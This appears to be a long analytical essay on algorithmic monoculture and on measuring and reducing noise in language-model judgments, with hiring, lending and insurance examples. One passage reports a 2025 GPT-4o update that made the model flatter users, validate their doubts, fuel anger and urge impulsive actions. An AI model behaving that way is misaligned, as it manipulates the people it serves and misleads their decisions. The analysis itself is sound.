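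Manish Raghavan, who proved the two-firm result with Kleinberg, has since defended monoculture against the charge that it excludes people. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that when the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whether firms use one algorithm or many. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten are left without a job either way. Rejection by one firm also doesn't mean rejection by all, because firms that share a ranking move down the list as candidates take jobs. The first firm's runner-up is the second firm's top remaining candidate.

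The bank example also changes if each of the ten banks has money for exactly 80 loans. With 1,000 applicants, the banks will serve 800 people and leave out 200, whether or not they share a model. The earlier figures came from a fixed threshold, under which independent banks lend to practically everyone and banks with a shared model lend to only 80%. Hedden and Raghavan concede that a shared algorithm excludes more people if thresholds are fixed. But that comparison assumes there are more loans, or more jobs, when the algorithms differ, and they see no reason to expect this in hiring.

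The pymetrics classifiers used a fixed threshold, so a shared vendor could increase the number of people who never got past screening. Hedden and Raghavan would reply that passing screening is worth little unless it leads to a job, and that the number of vacancies is the same whether or not employers share a vendor.

They also answer several other versions of the objection:

- **One biased algorithm could shut out a whole group.** It could, if it ranked the whole group at the bottom. But many different algorithms can also leave a group without jobs, even if none of them ranks it last. With 90 firms hiring one person each, somebody whom every algorithm ranks second may get nothing, because each firm hires its own favourite. Which system is riskier depends on how biased the available algorithms are.
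- **A single ranking gives some people no chance at all.** A shared algorithm can include some randomness. Even if it does not, certainty may come closer to a fair allocation than an even lottery. If one candidate deserves a 90% chance and another 10%, giving the job to the first is closer to that than tossing a coin.
- **The same people will lose every year.** A decent algorithm responds to new qualifications and recent work, so its ranking changes. Separate algorithms can leave out the same person even when all their rankings change. If one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A, then B is left without a job, and the same happens if both firms reverse their rankings the next year.

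The reply is convincing about how many people are left out, but it does not show how many of them deserved a loan. If the shared model ranks a reliable borrower near the bottom by mistake, every bank makes that mistake, and a less reliable borrower gets the loan. With separate models, the reliable borrower would probably rank higher at some bank. Either way, 200 people are left out, but the number left out by mistake can differ.

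Hedden and Raghavan simulated firms choosing among 1,000 candidates using noisy estimates of each candidate's quality. The firms hired better people on average when each had an independent estimate than when all shared one equally accurate estimate. Sharing therefore left out more of the good candidates, although it left out no more people overall. Independent estimates are a best case for separate algorithms because, as Hedden and Raghavan note, different algorithms make many of the same errors, as do different hiring managers. Their example is managers who overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents.

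They also argue that competition limits the damage. A firm can hire good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks, so firms have a reason to look for independent information. In one generalisation of Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, firms that choose freely between shared and independent rankings always achieve at least half of the best possible total, and usually much more. This may do little for an applicant with one unusual feature, who has to wait until some firm finds it profitable to look beyond the shared algorithm.

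### Where places are not fixed

Hedden and Raghavan extend the reply to lending and college admissions "to a first approximation". It fits college admissions well, since a college that turns one student away usually admits another. It fits lending less well, because a bank that rejects a borrower can buy government bonds instead of lending the money to someone else. If a shared model wrongly classed a whole type of small business as risky, total lending to small businesses could fall.

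The reply does not apply to content moderation, because a platform has no fixed number of posts to approve. If ten platforms use the same model and it wrongly flags a post, the post disappears from all ten and no other post takes its place. Insurance claims are similar. An insurer should pay every valid claim, so wrongly rejecting one does not cause it to pay another.

A correct diagnosis is not a scarce resource like an organ for transplant, so if a shared model misses a disease in one patient, no other patient gets a better diagnosis as a result. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work. Their example of a setting without fixed places is film awards, where every jury can choose the same actor. They accept that a shared ranking would leave out more actors in that setting.

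In hiring, the fixed number of job openings therefore protects applicants as a group from a shared error. Many judgments that institutions now give to language models, such as assessing claims or answering medical questions, lack this protection.

### What a shared model may never learn

The objection that Hedden and Raghavan find "perhaps the most compelling" concerns learning over time. Suppose doctors choose between two treatments, and each doctor picks the one with the better record so far. If the better treatment happens to fail its first few patients, they all switch to the other, and nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

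If the chance of such an unlucky start is 10%, doctors who share one record have a 10% chance of all abandoning the better treatment. If five groups of doctors keep separate records and their early luck is independent, all five abandon it only once in 100,000 times. Otherwise, at least one group keeps using the better treatment, and anyone who later compares the five records can identify it. Hedden and Raghavan prove that when there are two options, a community with one shared record is more likely, over a long enough period, to misidentify the better option than a community with separate records.

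In hiring simulations with 100 candidates and 200 rounds, firms with independent starting information hired better people and learned more about who was good than firms that shared a ranking. This happened even though the firms sharing a ranking could not all employ the same person and so had to try some lower-ranked candidates.

Hedden and Raghavan do not think the objection is decisive. Large platforms already show some results that look second-best in order to learn about them, and users who ignore the recommendations also produce useful information. In their simulations, a single algorithm that combined all the firms' information hired better people than separate algorithms did and learned roughly as much. They admit that combining it all may be impractical, since it would mean collecting the opinion of every hiring manager the algorithm was supposed to replace.

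### Faults that reach every user at once

A model in wide use can also go wrong suddenly. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and on April 28 it began withdrawing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts the number of people using ChatGPT each week at the time at about 500 million, and acknowledges that a single default personality can't suit them all. Human advisers can flatter too, but hundreds of thousands of them would not all become more flattering within a few days.

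OpenAI could also reverse the change for everyone within days, whereas retraining that many human advisers would take years and work on only some of them. But withdrawing the update removed only what it had added. Fortune (2025) reported that experts see flattery as an industry-wide problem with no easy fix.

A case from 2026 took longer to resolve. In March and April, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

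| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to reduce delays | March 4 | April 7 | 34 |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions | March 26 | April 10 | 15 |
| An instruction to write shorter messages | April 16 | April 20 | 4 |

The fault was in the settings and software around the models, and none of these changes altered the models' weights. Customers who used the models directly, without Claude Code or two related products, were unaffected. The first change was a deliberate trade-off that users could undo, though most did not.

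The company began investigating in early March, but it could not at first distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Each of the three shared faults affected different users at different times, so together they looked like noise, with quality declining widely but inconsistently. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews as well as several kinds of test, and two unrelated experiments hid it from the staff who tried to reproduce it. Some users felt dismissed, and Fortune (2026) quotes one who accused the company of having "pretended nothing was wrong".

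Correcting one fault can also introduce another. Anthropic added the instruction to write shorter messages because a new model was wordy, and weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Broader tests then showed a 3% drop on one measure of performance for two models, and Anthropic removed the instruction.

A shared model spreads a fault to more institutions but lets the provider correct it for all of them at once, so whether sharing is better depends on how quickly somebody finds the fault. Suppose a hundred insurers each assess 1,000 claims a day, and a fault wrongly rejects 1% of them. If each insurer has its own system, with one such fault a year that takes 30 days to find, the insurers wrongly reject 30,000 claims a year in total. One shared system with one such fault lasting 30 days also produces 30,000 wrong rejections, all in the same month. If complaints from a hundred insurers allow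 the provider to find the fault in three days, the number falls to 3,000, and sharing is better.

However, sharing a model removes a warning sign. When one insurer's own system fails, its rejection rate rises above its competitors' rates. When a shared system fails, all the rates rise together, and the insurers may conclude that the claims have changed. Small, permanent losses are even harder to detect. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that the decline in hiring quality in their model could persist without any shock to draw attention to it.

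Hedden and Raghavan argue that a single algorithm makes discrimination easier to detect and eliminate, because the outcomes depend directly on one ranking. The pymetrics data support this only in part, because central records made the analysis possible but the large racial gaps appeared only when researchers examined positions separately. American guidelines generally call for scrutiny when one group's success rate is less than four fifths of another's. The vendor's researchers had looked at all applications together and found no racial gap that large. Across all positions, 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants got a recommendation, a ratio of 0.90. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6% of positions failed the four-fifths test for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

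Correcting a model does not correct the decisions it has already made. An insurer whose model wrongly rejected claims for a month has to find those claims and assess them again. To do that, it must have kept the files and know when the fault began, which it may have to learn from the model's provider.

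## Which remedies for human noise work on models

Organisations deal with inconsistent human judgment by averaging several judgments, asking the same person again later, getting a second opinion, writing guidelines or letting people appeal to another judge. Each remedy works only if errors behave in a certain way, and a model's errors may not. A model's error has four parts: a constant bias, a part fixed by the case, a part fixed by the case and prompt together, and sampling noise. A remedy can remove one part without changing the others.

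### Asking again

Averaging people's estimates works because their errors partly cancel. When Francis Galton collected about 800 guesses of an ox's weight, the average was 1,197 pounds and the true weight was 1,198.

One person can get some of this benefit alone. In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people factual questions and then, without warning, asked for a second guess. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than either one. An immediate second guess was worth about a tenth as much as another person's guess, and one made three weeks later about a third. The delay presumably helps because people forget their first answer and think afresh. Chicago Booth's *The Hazards of Second-Guessing* reports that making the process more explicit can cancel the benefit.

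A model gains nothing from the three-week wait, because it retains nothing between separate requests. The machine counterpart is voting over repeated samples, a method Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022 as self-consistency. The software sends the same prompt several times at a temperature above zero, has the model reason to an answer each time, and keeps the most common answer. If the answers are amounts of money, the software could average them instead.

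Voting over repeated runs reduces sampling noise but leaves the other three parts of the error. It can also lower accuracy on claims the model usually gets wrong. Suppose a model decides one claim correctly in 60% of runs and another in 40%. A majority of 25 runs is right about 85% of the time on the first claim and 15% on the second. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that, for small models, voting over 64 samples did worse than a single sample on most of the hard science problems it tested. Neither agreement among a few samples nor the model's uncertainty about its next token was a usable warning that voting would hurt.

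Voting across repeated runs does almost nothing if the model rarely changes its answer. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), models stood in for individual voters, and Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of the voters. Using five runs instead of one made no statistically detectable difference to errors for the worst-represented group. Open-ended tasks have more run-to-run variation for repetition to remove. When models listed uses for plastic bottles, this variation made up 11% to 34% of the total variance, according to *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026).

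Reasoning makes unanimous answers harder to interpret. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in the same models. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers were more likely to match when reasoning was on. Weighting votes by confidence did not beat a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and test.

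### Asking in different words

Averaging over prompts means running a case through several prompts with the same meaning and combining the answers. It is meant to reduce the part of the error that repeating a single prompt does not.

In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) had two models sort 500 questions by the type of answer they called for, such as a person, a place or a number. Liu used 20 prompts, half formal and half conversational. Every prompt listed the same categories, and the temperature was zero. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8% depending on the prompt, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 39.2% to 75.6%. GPT-4o mini did best when told to examine the question's meaning and identify the type of answer, and worst when asked what kind of answer somebody asking the question would expect.

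GPT-4o mini gave the same label under two different prompts about 71% of the time. When Liu took a majority vote over several prompts, agreement between votes rose to nearly 90% with five prompts and 95% with ten. Liu also reports that average accuracy rose by about 9%. The 95% figure probably overstates the benefit, because Liu had only 20 prompts to draw from. Two random groups of ten would share about five prompts, which alone raises their agreement.

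Liu's second task was to grade the truth of 1,200 political statements on a six-point scale. Pairs of prompts gave identical grades to 46% to 71% of the statements, so the wording changed many answers. This doesn't fit well with Liu's description of the results as "stubborn consistency", meaning that the model reaches the same wrong answer whatever the wording. The rate of agreement, rather than the answers, stayed fairly steady from one pair to the next. Liu is still right that voting cannot correct an error shared by every prompt. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that majority voting has a ceiling that varying the input does not raise.

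The other annotation study, *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, measured the shifts of 8 to 28 percentage points from restructured clauses by asking which of two business models was more likely to succeed. Replacing words with synonyms made no significant difference, while turning verbs into nouns moved the answers by 16.5 points. These figures are averages over 20 runs per wording, but they all concern one pair of business models. Single runs would have been unreliable, because over 100 runs of an identical prompt, the probability that GPT-4o gave to one of the options ranged from 68% to 92%.

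The study's protocol for a single label recommends three to five wordings, 20 runs of each and two models, which can come to 200 calls per text. Most of those calls serve to measure the variation, and the protocol allows one greedy run per prompt for the final labels. As a way to reduce error, 20 runs of each wording would be poor value. Kishore shows why with simulated ratings, where reliability is 1 if the scores would rank the cases in the same order under any acceptable prompt and model:

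| Design | Calls per case | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, one model, one run | 1 | 0.74 |
| One prompt, one model, five runs | 5 | 0.78 |
| Four prompts, one model | 4 | 0.84 |
| One prompt, three models | 3 | 0.87 |
| Two prompts, two models | 4 | 0.88 |

The order of these designs depends on the variances that Kishore put into the simulation, so another task could favour prompts over models.

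*Mind Your Format* (2024) found that combining five templates raised accuracy and usually made results depend less on which templates were chosen. Smaller groups were sometimes unstable because one bad template could lower accuracy. Simple voting worked poorly when there were many categories.

### Written guidelines

Guidelines reduce disagreement among people who have different ideas of what they are judging. A model can have the same problem. In the strategy study, asking which business model was better written, rather than more likely to succeed, moved the answers by 12 to 13 points. Telling the model to answer as an environmental activist rather than as the founder moved them by 85 points. The model was right to answer a different question differently, and guidelines are useful because it responds to such changes. The protocol recommends giving concrete examples for every point on a rating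 scale, as organisations do for human raters.

Guidelines can also specify the form of the answer. Messing compared four prompts on MMLU and found accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. A fifth prompt lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Counting those as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%.

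Hiding irrelevant information is another remedy that works on models. Saying that Elon Musk, rather than an unknown backer, supported one of the business models moved the answers by about 13 points. A famous backer might improve a company's chances, so the name may have been partly relevant in this case. When a name has no bearing on the judgment, removing it from the file keeps both people and models from reacting to it.

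Guidelines may not correct a model's reaction to formatting such as a blank line, because they work through their meaning and that reaction does not depend on meaning. Naming the separator in the prompt helped one model find where its examples ended, but no list of instructions can cover every formatting feature. An insurer might therefore prefer to keep the formatting the same in every prompt.

### Fixing one format for everyone

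In the water-damage example, the model valued a 10,000-dollar claim at 12,000 on the usual form and at 9,000 when the form had an extra blank line. If the insurer used software to delete blank lines before forms reach the model, a noise audit would show no noise, but every office would overpay by 2,000. Adding the blank line to every form would produce the same audit result and leave the claimant 1,000 short.

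Testing both formats on old claims may not identify a better one, because each may be more accurate on different claims. Suppose a fire-damage claim, also worth 10,000 dollars, comes out at 9,000 on the usual form and 12,000 with the blank line. Across the two claims, both formats have an average error of plus 500 dollars and a root-mean-square error of about 1,580, so neither is the better choice. Averaging the two formats' estimates gives 10,500 for each claim, which reduces the root-mean-square error to 500.

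Real models behave partly like this. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, compared the gap between the best and worst templates overall with the gap on individual examples. On average, general differences in template quality could not explain 54% of the gap on an individual example, so choosing the best template cannot remove that part. The share was only 15% on HellaSwag, where a few templates did badly on everything and an insurer could avoid them. It also fell from 66% in a small Qwen model to 41% in a larger one. The largest models in the study had 8 billion parameters, so the share may be lower in the strongest models.

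The table shows how fixing a format affects disagreement and error. It uses the invented figures from the earlier example, in which one judgment has a standard deviation of 1,000 dollars, and the case accounts for 60% of the variance, the prompt for 25% and sampling noise for 15%. Both columns are standard deviations and exclude the constant bias.

| Procedure | Difference between two offices (dollars) | Error (dollars) |
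|---|---|---|
| Each office uses its own format, one run | 894 | 1,000 |
| Each office uses its own format, ten runs | 728 | 930 |
| All offices use one format, one run | 548 | 1,000 |
| All offices use one format, ten runs | 173 | 930 |
| Each office uses its own ten formats, one run each | 283 | 800 |
| All offices use the same ten formats, one run each | 173 | 800 |

Having every office use the same format cuts the disagreement between them by more than a third but does not change the error. Offices look more consistent when they all run a single format ten times than when each chooses its own ten formats, but their valuations are less accurate. The best procedure in the table is for all offices to average over the same ten formats, which takes no more runs than repeating one format ten times.

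A written rule for human assessors can also be arbitrary. Suppose the insurer tells its staff to deduct 10% for every year of a floor's age, when the true loss of value is 7%. Every assessor will then deduct too much. But a claimant can read the rule, work out what it costs them and argue that it is too harsh, and an assessor who sees it produce an absurd result can ask for an exception. A rule that forms must contain no blank lines seems to have nothing to do with payments, so nobody would think to contest it. Its effect on a claim can't be seen until someone runs the claim through the model with and without the blank lines.

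Fixing the format makes two people with the same damage more likely to receive the same payment. It also makes errors more stable, so they are easier to find and correct. These are good reasons to fix the format after measuring its errors, but a drop in disagreement isn't necessarily a gain in accuracy.

Developers can try to remove the sensitivity itself by training a model on many versions of each prompt. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) found in *Prompt-Robust Language Models* that this improved results, but a gap of 40% to 57% between the best and worst prompts remained with every method they tried. Sadrieh's own training method roughly halved the variation on individual examples in two small models, but it too can turn noise into a shared error. The retrained model gave the same answer under every template on four of six especially unstable problems, and at least one of those four answers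 was wrong.

### Second opinions from other models

A second opinion is useful if the second judge makes different mistakes. Copies of a model don't meet this condition. Separately trained models seem to meet it only in part, since the nine-model panel was worth about two independent votes.

Models differ in severity, much as people do. In the strategy study, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the same business model in all 20 runs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the other one 85% of the time. In Messing's analysis of safety ratings, the choice of judge model accounted for 43.8% of the variance and prompt wording alone for less than 0.5%. Using three prompts and three judges cut the standard error of the average rating by 49%, at nine times the cost. Increasing to five prompts, with eight runs of each combination, cost 120 times as much as the original design and reduced the error by only another 5%.

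Averaging over models can bring individual judgments closer to people's too. Messing had models predict which of two chatbot responses a human voter preferred in 4,676 comparisons. With ratings on a five-point scale, a single model agreed with the voter 67.0% of the time, and an average over three models and five prompts agreed 72.5%. When the models compared the two responses directly, averaging raised agreement only from 68.3% to 69.6%.

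These gains are possible even when the models' errors are highly correlated. Averaging reduces differences in severity, which matter most on borderline ratings, but it cannot remove a mistake that all the models make. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Weaker models can outvote the best one, and they often do when they agree with one another.

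For an insurer, the best single model is therefore the right benchmark for a panel. Beating the panel's average member is easy.

### Appeals and human review

In an appeal, unlike a vote, a second judge can replace the first decision. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) calls a replacement a rescue if it corrects an error and a regression if it makes a right answer wrong. Suppose a model decides 1,000 claims and gets 100 wrong, and a reviewer who errs independently is also wrong 10% of the time. If the reviewer decides every claim again, there are 90 rescues and 90 regressions, so 100 decisions are still wrong.

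Appeals help because people with a grievance choose which cases are reviewed. If there are 100 wrong decisions, and claimants appeal 80 of them along with 40 right ones, a reviewer who corrects 72 of the wrong decisions and wrongly reverses 4 of the right ones reduces the total number of errors to 32. This assumes the errors are rejections or underpayments, since few people appeal against being paid too much. Another copy of the model with the same prompt will correct almost none of the errors if it repeats itself as often as Claude did in the voting study. A different model is a better choice, but how much better is uncertain. In a study of competition mathematics, overrides by another model could improve a weaker model's results, but the study did not establish any advantage over using the more accurate model from the start.

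A human reviewer is the most independent check available, because people do not react to trailing spaces or to how software splits words. But human reviewers have ordinary judgment noise and may share biases that the model learned from people. Independence also depends on the procedure, so the strategy protocol sends difficult cases to two reviewers who cannot see the model's answer, and a third person settles disagreements.

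The protocol selects those cases by low agreement between prompts or models, near-ties and invalid outputs. This sends reviewers the cases where the model's output is unstable, but it misses errors on which every run, prompt and model agrees. An insurer can check for such errors by also sending reviewers a random sample of the unanimous cases. If 2% of the unanimous decisions are wrong, a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one error. For decisions with serious legal or material consequences for individuals, such as hiring or diagnosis, the study recommends against relying on the model except as advice under strict human oversight.

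### What to measure before choosing

Messing recommends a small pilot over the prompts and models that the organisation might really use, since one or two sources usually account for most of the variation. An insurer could take 300 old claims whose correct payments people established without seeing a model's answer. It could then run each claim three times in each of four formats on two models, for a total of 7,200 runs. Four comparisons would guide the choice:

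- If answers to an identical prompt vary a lot, averaging over runs is worth paying for.
- If answers vary between formats, the insurer should check whether the same format is best on most claims. If so, it can adopt that format. If not, it should average over several.
- If the models differ, their errors should be compared case by case, and a panel should have to beat the better model.
- If a large error remains after all this averaging, only a better model, a correction based on known payments or human review can reduce it.

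The insurer should keep some of these claims as a fixed test set and rerun them whenever the model or the form changes. The strategy protocol suggests using 30 to 50 items for yes-or-no decisions and investigating if Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, moves by 0.05. Even 50 items are too few, because each changed answer moves kappa by about 0.04 when the decisions are evenly split, so two changed answers would trigger an investigation. Several hundred claims would give a much steadier reading.

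Two assessors should also value each of the 300 claims separately, so that the insurer can tell whether its staff are more consistent than its model.
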